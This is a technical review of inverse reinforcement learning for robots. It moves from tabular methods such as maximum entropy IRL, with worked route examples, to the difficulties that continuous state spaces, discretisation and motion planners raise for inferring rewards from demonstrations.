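# Learning reward functions for robots from demonstration in continuous space: from tabular inverse reinforcement learning to motion planning

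## Inferring a reward from demonstrations when the states can be listed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts from recorded behaviour, such as a person driving a car or moving a robot arm, and searches for a reward under which that behaviour would have been a good choice. Control engineers mostly call the same problem inverse optimal control and write of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented one of the first algorithms. Theory over the next eight years mostly assumed that the states could be listed in a table. This is impossible in the continuous space where robots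 move, but most methods for robots approximate the tabular methods and use their terms.

Researchers usually infer rewards from demonstrations because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the choice of lane. They wrote that they could drive well but could not write down the weights. Engineers who cannot specify the weights adjust the reward by trial and error until the robot behaves as they want, whereas a recording of good driving is much easier to get. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success on hardware, in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 measured properties of flight and used the resulting reward to train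 a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

### States, actions and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a road network, the states might be road segments and the actions the turns available at the end of each.

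A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a state is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right].$$

Value iteration finds the best policy by filling in a table with one entry per state. It starts with zeros everywhere and sweeps through the table again and again, replacing each entry by

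$$V_{k+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s').$$

On each sweep, the effect of a reward spreads one step further from the state that carries it. Once the values stop changing, the action that attains the maximum in each state is optimal. According to the lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Planning and Control*, one sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, and the number of sweeps grows polynomially in $|S|$, $|A|$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Finding the best behaviour for a given reward is called the forward problem. Most IRL algorithms solve it once per round of learning, so they repeat this computation many times.

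A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "in the right-hand lane" or "metres of motorway". In nearly all the early work, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so learning a reward means learning the weights $w$. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start to the end of one motion. The learner knows the features and, in the classical version, the transition probabilities.

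### Why not copy the actions

A simpler approach is to skip the reward and train a function that maps each state to the action the demonstrator took there. Abbeel and Ng objected that a memorised trajectory is useless on a highway, where the traffic is different each time. They also called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and that claim is still the main argument for IRL in robotics.

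Their evidence that a reward is a more "succinct" description of a task than a policy came from a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Learning the reward brought performance close to the expert's after a few demonstrated trajectories. A method that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The test favours learning the reward, because 64 weights describe the reward fully while a policy has to cover 16,384 cells. The reward learner was also given the transition probabilities and exactly the right features, and for a robot on rough ground, often neither is available.

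The claim that rewards are "transferable" is a separate one. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change to the environment, such as in the noise of the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to new states. Their argument is about what a reward is, and whether the rewards that algorithms recover transfer this way is an empirical question.

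### From consistent rewards to matched features

Ng and Russell began by asking which rewards make a known policy optimal. Name the action that the policy takes in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Since $R(s)$ depends on the state alone, it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the step: the policy is optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state, for every action $a$. The value is itself a linear function of the reward, $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, so the condition becomes a set of linear inequalities:

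$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a.$$

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, as do many other rewards. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the consistent rewards, the one that makes the demonstrator's actions beat the next-best actions by the widest margin. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), this also requires a cap on the size of the reward and a penalty that pushes most of its entries to zero. With infinitely many states, it is impossible to write down all the inequalities, so the method in the slides checks a sample of them.

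Abbeel and Ng changed the target. They gave up on finding the true reward and looked for a policy that does as well as the expert under it, whatever it is. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted feature totals it can expect to run up, $\mu(\pi) = E[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)]$. With a linear reward the value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a learned policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, then for every weight vector of length at most 1

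$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon,$$

and that includes the unknown true one. Matching features is enough.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the new optimal policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls to $\epsilon$. The number of rounds and the bound on how many demonstrations suffice both depend on the number of features, not the number of states. The bound on demonstrations is very conservative. With 10 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, and 95% confidence, it is about 12,000 trajectories.

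In their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute demonstration per driving style, ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. The learned controllers matched the demonstrations closely. The "nice" driver and its controller both spent 60% of the time in the right-hand lane, while the controller for a "nasty" driver who aimed for other cars hit them slightly more often than the driver did. The weights mostly look sensible, with collisions at −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. But for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at +0.009. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees the behaviour but not the weights.

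### The maximum entropy model

If the demonstrator is at all imperfect, usually no single optimal policy reproduces the demonstrated feature totals, but many different mixtures of policies do, so feature matching alone does not determine which mixture to choose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by using a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Of all distributions whose average features match the demonstrations, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least information beyond what the match requires.

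That choice fixes the form of the distribution. Write $f_\zeta$ for the summed features of trajectory $\zeta$ and $\theta$ for the weights. Maximising $-\sum P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ under the matching constraint, with $\theta$ as the multiplier on that constraint, makes $\log P(\zeta)$ equal to $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ plus a constant. So

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

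Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by $e$. The partition function $Z$ normalises the distribution by summing a term for every possible trajectory. If actions have random outcomes, each term is also multiplied by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues justified this extension by assuming the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived the resulting distribution properly, as the one closest to the dynamics alone that matches the features.

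To fit the weights, one maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Let $\tilde f$ be their average feature totals. The average log-likelihood is $\theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, plus a constant if the transitions are random, and the second term differentiates to

$$\nabla \log Z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\, e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta) f_\zeta.$$

The gradient is therefore

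$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - E_\theta[f],$$

the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts the model expects. Where it reaches zero, the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The likelihood has a single peak in $\theta$, so following the gradient cannot get stuck on a lesser one. All the difficulty sits in the second term, the expectation over every trajectory there is.

### Three routes, by hand and by table

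Suppose three routes lead from home to work, with lengths 4, 5 and 6. Length is the only feature and its weight is −1. The three exponentials are $e^{-4} = 0.0183$, $e^{-5} = 0.0067$ and $e^{-6} = 0.0025$, which add up to $Z = 0.0275$. Dividing each exponential by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the expected length is about 4.42.

If the demonstrated trips average 4.2, the gradient is $4.2 - 4.42 = -0.22$, so the weight decreases and penalizes long routes more heavily. A full step takes the weight to −1.22 and the expected length to about 4.34. Further steps settle at a weight of about −1.72, where the probabilities are 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03 and the expected length is 4.2. If the demonstrator had always taken the shortest route, no finite weight would have matched the average length, and the weight would have kept decreasing towards minus infinity. The size of a maximum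 entropy weight therefore reflects how consistent the demonstrator was as well as what the demonstrator cared about.

Three routes are easy to list. The number of routes through a real map grows exponentially with their length, and here the table earns its keep. Put the same three routes on a small map: home to junction A is 2 long, home to junction B is 4, A to work is 2, A to B is 1 and B to work is 2. The backward pass starts at the goal and gives each place the summed weight of all ways to finish from there:

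$$Z_{\text{work}} = 1,\quad Z_B = e^{-2} = 0.135,\quad Z_A = e^{-2} + e^{-1} Z_B = 0.185,\quad Z_{\text{home}} = e^{-2} Z_A + e^{-4} Z_B = 0.0275.$$

The last number is again the partition function, computed without listing any routes. The probability of taking a road is its share of the total at the junction where it starts. This probability is 0.91 for the road from home to A and 0.73 for the road from A straight to work.

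The forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how likely the traveller is to visit each place. The traveller visits A with probability 0.91 and B with probability $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.27 = 0.33$. Multiplying each road's length by the probability of using it and summing gives an expected length of 4.42, as before. In general, the expected features are the sum of each state's features multiplied by its expected number of visits. The passes resemble value iteration, but they sum over actions instead of taking the maximum.

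On this map the answer is exact, because a turn always leads where it should and every route ends at work. With random transitions the published passes are only approximate, as Snoswell and colleagues found on going back to them. The reason is a little subtle. The maximum entropy distribution gives extra probability to lucky outcomes, since a trajectory that happens to land in a good state has a higher total reward. The forward pass of 2008 ignores this and moves the traveller with the plain transition probabilities. Exact passes keep two tables. With rewards on states, no discounting and trajectories all $L$ states long, the first table holds the weight of all ways to arrive, $\alpha_1(s) = p_0(s)e^{R(s)}$ for starting probabilities $p_0$ and then

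$$\alpha_{t+1}(s') = e^{R(s')} \sum_{s,a} \alpha_t(s)\, T(s' \mid s,a),$$

and the second holds the weight of all ways to finish, $\beta_L(s) = 1$ and

$$\beta_t(s) = \sum_{a,s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{R(s')} \beta_{t+1}(s').$$

The probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ is $\alpha_t(s)\beta_t(s)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the last column of $\alpha$. Snoswell and colleagues also handle trajectories of different lengths by padding the shorter ones with a dummy state, and they keep the running time proportional to $|S|^2|A|L$.

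The error matters in practice, at least on small random problems. On FrozenLake, a toy grid of 16 slippery cells, Snoswell and colleagues learned rewards from 50 demonstrations and measured the value lost, under the true reward, by acting on the learned one. The average loss was 55 with the exact passes, 634 with the 2008 version, and 597 with Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 revision. Most of the 55 comes from unlucky demonstrations, since even the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When the failed attempts were removed, the loss fell to zero.

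### Taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues first tested the maximum entropy model on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces they had collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment. Each trip is its own MDP because destinations differ, but all trips share one set of weights on 22 features of roads and turns. The model was given only the start and end of 7,403 held-out trips, and its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based IRL method and 72.4% for minimising expected travel time.

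The next best model, which matched 77.7% of the distance, assigns a probability to each action in proportion to the exponentiated value of the best route that follows it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this approach with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The maximum entropy model's gain of one percentage point in matched distance is modest. It measures prediction on the same road network, and the study did not use the learned reward to drive a car.

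Although the founding experiment had a finite table and fully known transitions, Ziebart and colleagues normalised over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every path in the network, to save time and exclude loops. Snoswell and colleagues later ran the 2008 algorithm on taxi data from Porto, on a network of similar size. It did far worse than a rule that always takes the shortest route, while the exact passes beat that rule. Training each model took about eight hours on a 24-core machine.

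### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

None of this identifies a unique reward. Adding 10 to the reward of each of the three routes multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Two features that always rise and fall together, such as length and travel time at a constant speed, can share the weight between them in any proportion. The older assumption of a perfectly optimal demonstrator leaves even more rewards possible, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Maximum entropy determines which distribution over trajectories to use, but it does not distinguish between rewards that produce the same distribution, and those rewards may produce different distributions once the robot or the scene changes.

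### What a motion planner works with

Value iteration returns an action for every state, and the backward pass returns a sum over every path. Most robot planners instead start from the geometry of the machine and look for one good motion, often under time pressure. For example, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a drone whose trajectory planner produces about ten plans a second.

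A robot's configuration space is the set of all positions it can take. For an arm with seven joints, the space has seven dimensions, one for each joint angle, and each point specifies the pose of the whole arm. An obstacle becomes a forbidden region in this space, usually with a complicated shape. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes under a control input, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where the state $x$ often includes velocities as well as positions. They limit which curves the robot can follow. For example, a car can't slide sideways into a parking space beside it, though it can get there by another path.

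Trajectory optimisation starts with a guess at the whole motion, perhaps a straight line through configuration space, and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the total cost while keeping it consistent with the dynamics and clear of obstacles. It returns one trajectory, with the controls to execute it if the optimiser models the dynamics. The result is typically only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it. A trajectory that passes an obstacle on the other side might have a lower cost, and a different first guess could have led to it.

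Graph search needs a finite set of configurations with connections between them, such as the cells of a grid over the ground. Dijkstra's algorithm and the faster A* explore outwards from the start in order of cost and return the lowest-cost path in the graph. How good that path is for the robot depends on how finely the graph covers the space, but a grid with 100 cells per joint would need $10^{14}$ cells for a seven-jointed arm.

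RRT*, an optimal version of the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), avoids the grid by sampling. It draws a random configuration, grows the tree a short way towards it from the nearest existing node, and attaches the new node to whichever neighbour gives the lowest-cost route from the start. It then reconnects other nearby nodes through the new one wherever that lowers the cost of reaching them. When time runs out, it returns the best path to the goal it has found. Under mild conditions, the cost of that path approaches the optimum as the number of samples grows. At any finite time, however, the path is only approximately optimal, and a second run with different random samples returns a different one.

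Model predictive control (MPC) replans as the robot moves, because the actual motion may differ from the plan. At each step, the controller uses a model of the dynamics to optimise a short stretch of motion ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the robot's new state, and plans again. The optimiser may refine a single trajectory or, as in MPPI, sample many action sequences and average them. Either way, MPC returns one action for the robot's current state and a short plan, most of which it will discard.

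## What breaks when states and actions are continuous

At every step of learning, the maximum entropy method needs the expected features under the current weights, which it can compute exactly when the states can be listed in a table. A robot arm's joint angles and velocities can't be listed this way because each can take any value in a range. Engineers can divide the ranges into cells, but this causes problems with size, geometry and dynamics. If they keep the space continuous, they face an integral with no closed-form solution and a planner that returns a single path instead of a distribution. The computation needed for repeated planning and the choice of coordinates cause problems in both cases.

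### A table too large to fill

A seven-jointed arm has 14 state dimensions, an angle and a velocity for each joint. Dividing each dimension into ten bins gives $10^{14}$ cells, and storing one eight-byte value per cell takes 800 terabytes. These bins are still coarse, since each angle bin covers 36 degrees for a joint that turns full circle. If the torques are also divided into three settings per joint, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ actions, so one sweep of value iteration requires about $2 \times 10^{17}$ updates even if every action has a single outcome. At a billion updates per second, each sweep takes about seven years. Halving the width of the bins multiplies the number of cells by 16,384.

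Computation becomes slow at far smaller sizes. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, timed a single gradient step of the maximum entropy method on square grids. It took 0.017 seconds with 25 cells, about eight minutes with 2,025 and nearly six hours with 9,025. Between the last two grids, the number of cells grew 4.5-fold and the time 44-fold. These timings depend heavily on the code, and Snoswell and colleagues handled a far larger road network in hours, but better code does not close a gap of eight or nine orders of magnitude. On a simulated arm, a discretised learner became intractable beyond two links.

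### Straight lines come out too long

Suppose a vehicle drives 100 metres in a straight line across a grid where each cell connects to its eight neighbours. If it heads along an axis or a diagonal, the grid gives the right length. At 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two, the vehicle advances 92.4 metres along one axis and 38.3 along the other. The shortest grid route covers this with 54.1 metres of diagonal moves and 54.1 metres of straight ones, for a total of 108.2 metres, which is 8.2% too long. Smaller cells bring the route closer to the line but don't shorten it, because the smaller steps add up to the same total. Connecting each cell to sixteen neighbours reduces the worst error to about 2.7%.

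An 8% error in distance can reverse a conclusion about the driver. Suppose a straight 100-metre route crosses grass, and a 108.2-metre dogleg on gravel reaches the same point. If a perfectly rational driver takes the grass, that shows only that the driver's penalty per metre is at most 8.2% higher on grass than on gravel. On the grid both routes are 108.2 metres long, so the learner concludes that the penalty is no higher on grass, even if the driver mildly dislikes grass.

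Measuring the demonstration along its true path and using the grid only for the alternatives is worse. Every mixture of grid routes averages at least 108.2 metres, so the expected length can never match the demonstrated 100 metres, and the weight on length decreases without limit, as it did for the commuter who always took the shortest route.

The maximum entropy model also sums over routes, so its result depends on how many there are. There is exactly one shortest grid route along an axis. At 22.5 degrees with one-metre cells, the route has about 38 diagonal moves and 54 straight ones. These can come in any order, which gives about $10^{26}$ equally short routes. Each adds a term to the partition function, so the inferred weights depend partly on the demonstration's heading and the cell size.

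### Moves the robot cannot make

A grid of positions lets a car reverse its direction between one cell and the next. Adding velocity to the state does not fix this by itself. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a pendulum whose angle and angular velocity are divided into ten bins each. If the table allows moves between all adjacent cells, the pendulum can move from the bin of 0 to 36 degrees up to the next one while swinging fast in the opposite direction, which no torque can make it do.

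To remedy this, they fill in the table using the true dynamics. For each cell and each torque, they start the pendulum at the centre of the cell, hold the torque constant for a fixed time $\Delta t$, simulate the motion, and record the cell where it ends. The table now contains only moves that are possible from the centre of a cell. But the pendulum usually lands off-centre, and the next move starts from the centre of the new cell, so each transition usually adds a rounding error. A sequence of moves in the table may therefore be impossible for the real pendulum. Stocking and colleagues also point out that a real swing has no well-defined counterpart among the table's sequences.

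To measure the effect of rounding, they ran action sequences from the table through the true dynamics for five seconds and recorded how far from the goal the pendulum ended up. Finer cells reduced this distance, with little gain beyond 900 cells. Shorter time steps increased it because they mean more transitions and so more rounding. A very short step fails outright on a coarse grid. For example, at 0.6 radians per second the pendulum turns about 0.12 radians in 0.2 seconds. The edge of the cell is 0.31 radians from the centre, so the table rounds the pendulum back to where it started.

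Stocking and colleagues already knew the reward, which was to use little torque, and wanted to find which of 100 regions of the state space the demonstrator had to avoid. With a suitable time step, the method still ranked the true region among the five most likely after nine demonstrations at each table size from 100 to 1,600 cells. Rounding errors matter less in this task because it only requires knowing which regions a swing passes through. Learning a reward requires expected feature totals, which rounding errors directly affect.

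A pendulum that can change its length has four state dimensions, two positions and two velocities. For this pendulum, Stocking and colleagues divided each position into ten bins and each velocity into five, which gave 2,500 cells, and inference took about five minutes on one processor core. At the same resolution, a seven-jointed arm would need $50^7$ cells, or about 780 billion.

### The sum over trajectories becomes an integral

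Without cells, the partition function is

$$Z(\theta) = \int e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}\, d\zeta.$$

If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the controls determine the whole trajectory, so the integral over trajectories becomes an integral over the controls. With seven torques at each of 100 time steps, the integral has 700 dimensions. A grid with ten points per dimension would require evaluating $10^{700}$ trajectories.

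The backward pass still exists on paper. With dynamics $f$ and a reward $r(x,u)$ at each step, it reads

$$Z_t(x) = \int e^{r(x,u)}\, Z_{t+1}(f(x,u))\, du.$$

In the tabular case, each $Z_t$ is a list of numbers, but here it is a function on a 14-dimensional space, which in general no finite list can describe. The well-known exception is a linear system with a quadratic cost, where every $Z_t$ is the exponential of a quadratic and can be stored as a small matrix.

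The simplest such case has one control $u$ and a reward of $-\theta u^2$. Then $Z = \sqrt{\pi/\theta}$, and differentiating $\log Z$ gives an expected $u^2$ of $1/(2\theta)$. If the demonstrated controls have a mean square of 0.5, $\theta$ is 1, and no search is needed. These formulas no longer hold if the reward also includes a penalty for coming close to an obstacle.

In this example, if $\theta$ is zero or negative, the integral is infinite and the distribution does not exist. This problem never arises with a finite list of trajectories. A continuous learner has to bound the controls or make sure that the penalty on them keeps growing as they get larger.

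### One path where the gradient needs a distribution

A planner doesn't compute expected features. Replacing them with the features of the path planned under the current weights can give the gradient the wrong sign, even if the planner is perfect. This happens with the three routes of length 4, 5 and 6 and a demonstrated average of 4.2. At a weight of −1, the true gradient is negative, so the learner should penalise length more. But the planner returns the route of length 4, so the computed gradient is $4.2 - 4 = +0.2$ and the learner penalises length less. This continues until the weight passes zero. Then the planner switches to the longest route, the gradient jumps to $4.2 - 6 = -1.8$, and the weight goes back down. It never settles at −1.72, where the expected length matches the demonstrated average, because the planned length is always 4 or 6.

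The substitution is reasonable if the demonstrator always takes the best route and the planner finds that route too. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the route of length 4, but the planner runs out of time, or gets stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle, and returns the one of length 5. The gradient is then −1 whatever the weight is, so the learner keeps raising the penalty on length even though the error comes from the planner.

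More rounds of learning do not average this error away, because a planner can return a path with a higher cost than the optimum but never a lower one. With several features, the penalty grows most on those where the planner errs most. For example, a tree planner that returns zigzag paths will inflate the weight on length. The learned reward then reflects the planner's errors as well as the demonstrator's behavior, and the part due to those errors is wrong for any other planner. Li and Burdick make the related objection that methods that approximate the forward problem with sampled trajectories learn rewards that are only approximately optimal.

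### Planning again at every step

A table of values covers every starting state at once, whereas a planner finds a path for only one start, goal and scene. Learning therefore requires a new plan for every demonstration each time the reward weights change. With 50 demonstrations, 200 gradient steps and five seconds per plan, learning takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, and has to start over to try a different feature.

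Li and Burdick avoid the inner loop by turning the problem round. Instead of guessing a reward and solving for its value function, they let a neural network represent the optimal value $V$ directly and compute the reward from it:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

$V$ is by construction the optimal value for this $R$, whatever the network computes, so there is no need to solve for it. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions likely. At 9,025 states, a gradient step took 3.3 seconds instead of nearly six hours.

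They applied this to patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight while sitting on a force sensor. Describing the moving point on the sensor with a 100 by 100 grid and eight directions of velocity already takes 80,000 states. They estimate that 100 gradient steps take about a minute with their method and two to four weeks with the older ones.

The shortcut takes a maximum over a finite list of actions and requires the learner to know the transitions, at least around the states in the data. The reward is also no longer a weighted sum of features that an engineer chose, so nothing keeps it simple. In a simulated test, Li and Burdick found that the learned reward moved closer to the true one at first and then drifted away, even as the likelihood of the demonstrations kept rising, which they attributed to overfitting.

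### Maximum entropy depends on the coordinates

If the reward is zero everywhere, the maximum entropy distribution over a finite list gives every entry the same probability. A continuous space has no entries to count, so one has to decide how much room each set of poses takes up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the decision explicit. They define the entropy of a distribution $P$ over actions against a chosen reference measure $\lambda$,

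$$H(P) = -\int \log\frac{dP}{d\lambda}\, dP,$$

where $dP/d\lambda$ is the probability per unit of $\lambda$. The same choice arises for poses.

Suppose an arm moves in a plane and has two one-metre links, with an elbow angle $q$ that is zero when the arm is straight. The hand is $2\cos(q/2)$ metres from the shoulder. With zero reward, maximum entropy over joint angles makes all elbow angles equally likely, so the hand spends 20% of its time in the outermost 5% of its reach. Maximum entropy over hand positions spreads the hand evenly over the disc it can reach, so it spends 10% of its time there.

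The two models differ by a factor of $|\sin q|$, because a small change in both joint angles sweeps the hand over an area proportional to it. If a demonstrator uses all joint angles equally, a learner working in joint coordinates finds no preference. In hand coordinates, the arm is stretched out twice as often as the learner expects, so it infers a reward of $-\log|\sin q|$, which is highest when the elbow is straight or fully folded, even though the demonstrator doesn't prefer those poses.

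Each time step contributes one factor, and these multiply over the trajectory. At an elbow angle of 30 degrees, the factor is one half, so if the arm holds that pose for 50 steps, the two models differ by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, relative to holding the elbow at a right angle.

Changing from degrees to radians is harmless, because the constant factor cancels when dividing by $Z$. Dividing the space into cells doesn't remove the problem, because equal cells in joint angles and equal cells in hand positions imply different reference measures, and it is easy to choose one without noticing. Researchers can keep predictions the same across coordinate systems by fixing the reference measure $\lambda$, reporting it, and converting it when they change coordinates. The learned reward is still meaningful only together with the $\lambda$ used to learn it.

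### What theory guarantees

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports that early convergence proofs for IRL covered only the tabular case. Later proofs cover adversarial imitation, which trains a policy until a second model cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. These proofs concern the policy, not the recovery of the reward.

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, carried Ng and Russell's inequalities over to a continuous state. Their state is a single number between −1 and 1. They write the density of the next state as a series,

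$$P_a(s' \mid s) = \sum_{i,j} \phi_i(s')\, Z^{(a)}_{ij}\, \phi_j(s),$$

where the $\phi_i$ are orthonormal functions, such as sines and cosines of increasing frequency. The matrix of coefficients $Z^{(a)}$ (no relation to the partition function) takes the place of the transition matrix. If the reward is $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i(s)$ and the expert always takes action $a_1$, the policy is strictly optimal exactly when

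$$\alpha^\top \Big[\sum_{r=0}^{\infty} \gamma^r \big(Z^{(a_1)}\big)^r \big(Z^{(a_1)} - Z^{(a)}\big)\Big] \phi(s) > 0$$

for every state $s$ and every other action $a$.

The algorithm keeps the first $k$ basis functions, estimates the coefficients from sampled transitions, and checks the inequality at evenly spaced states. A bound on how fast the left side can change extends the check to the states in between. A linear program then picks the smallest suitable $\alpha$. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows roughly as $k^2 \log k$ and with the inverse square of the margin by which the expert's action beats the others.

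In tests on random polynomial transitions with three actions, the failure probability fell with the number of samples as the theorem predicts. The listed bound on the size of the coefficient matrices was 1.45, although the theorem requires less than 0.71 at the discount factor of 0.7, so the predicted scaling seems to hold somewhat beyond what the proof covers.

A robot arm does not meet these assumptions. It has 14 state dimensions and continuous torques, and a handful of demonstrations does not show the expert's action in every state. The series also needs a smooth density for the next state, but a deterministic model, the usual kind in motion planning, puts all the probability on one point and so has no density. Even a "correct" reward is a weak guarantee here, because any reward that makes the known policy optimal counts as correct.

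Dexter and colleagues expect the computation required to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the problem has special structure, such as a state that splits into small blocks that evolve independently. The joints of a robot arm do not evolve independently, because swinging the shoulder also puts a load on the elbow.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, allow continuous actions and learn from a finite set of demonstrations. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with a chosen probability, the error stays below a chosen tolerance. They look for a cost $c$ together with a function $u$, which plays the part of the lowest cost still to come, such that for every state $x$ and action $a$

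$$c(x,a) + \gamma\, E[u(x') \mid x,a] - u(x) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the extra cost of taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards. Its discounted total along the expert's trajectories must be at most $\varepsilon$. Together, the two conditions imply that the expert is within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal for the cost $c$, which is $101\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A normalisation rules out constant costs.

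This is a linear problem with infinitely many constraints. Kamoutsi and colleagues build $c$ and $u$ from a fixed set of functions and impose the constraints only at randomly drawn state-action pairs, without ever solving the forward problem. The dynamics must be Lipschitz, so a change in state or action changes the outcome by at most a proportional amount. Smooth deterministic models qualify, but contact is a problem because a gripper that just catches the edge of a table ends up in a very different place from one that just misses it. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

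The number of random state-action pairs the bound requires grows exponentially with the combined dimension of states and actions. For an arm with 14 state dimensions and seven torques, the combined dimension is 21, so halving the tolerance multiplies the required number of pairs by about two million. Kamoutsi and colleagues recommend the approach for small to medium-sized problems. Their test system has one state dimension, linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and the set of functions they supplied contains the true cost. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method needed far fewer samples than the bound requires.

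Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the setting closest to what roboticists do. They allow very general state and action spaces, assume a reward that is linear in known features, and do not require the demonstrations to cover the state space. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results had slower rates or needed full coverage. The error measure discounts changes to the weights that hardly affect behaviour, so it remains ambiguous how to divide the weight between features that always move together.

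Their result suggests that the number of demonstrations is not the main obstacle. But it applies to the exact minimiser of a loss that contains the best achievable value for each candidate reward, the counterpart of $\log Z$. Computing that value again requires evaluating the integral and solving the forward problem.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) gives a negative result for a one-step problem with two actions and a single feature that marks the first action. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any nonnegative weight on the feature explains its behavior, but if it deviates in even one state, only a weight of zero does. A learner must therefore observe the expert in every state to tell these cases apart, and a continuous space has infinitely many states. The example assumes a perfectly optimal expert. The maximum entropy model would treat a single deviation as a small amount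 of noise, which is one reason roboticists keep using it even though they can't compute it exactly.

### Ways out

Methods that work on robots give up some part of the exact computation:

- Use the planner's best path in place of the expectation, and accept the bias. Researchers have done this for an off-road vehicle, and with graph and tree search for an arm and a social robot.
- Replace the integral with a sum over a fixed set of candidate paths, as for a car on city streets.
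- Approximate the reward as a quadratic around each demonstration, where the integral has a formula.
- Hand the forward problem to a numerical optimal control solver, as in studies of human reaching.
- Estimate the expectation from sampled trajectories, as for a PR2 robot handling dishes and an all-terrain vehicle.
- Learn with the same controller that will later drive the robot, so that its errors are at least the same in both places.

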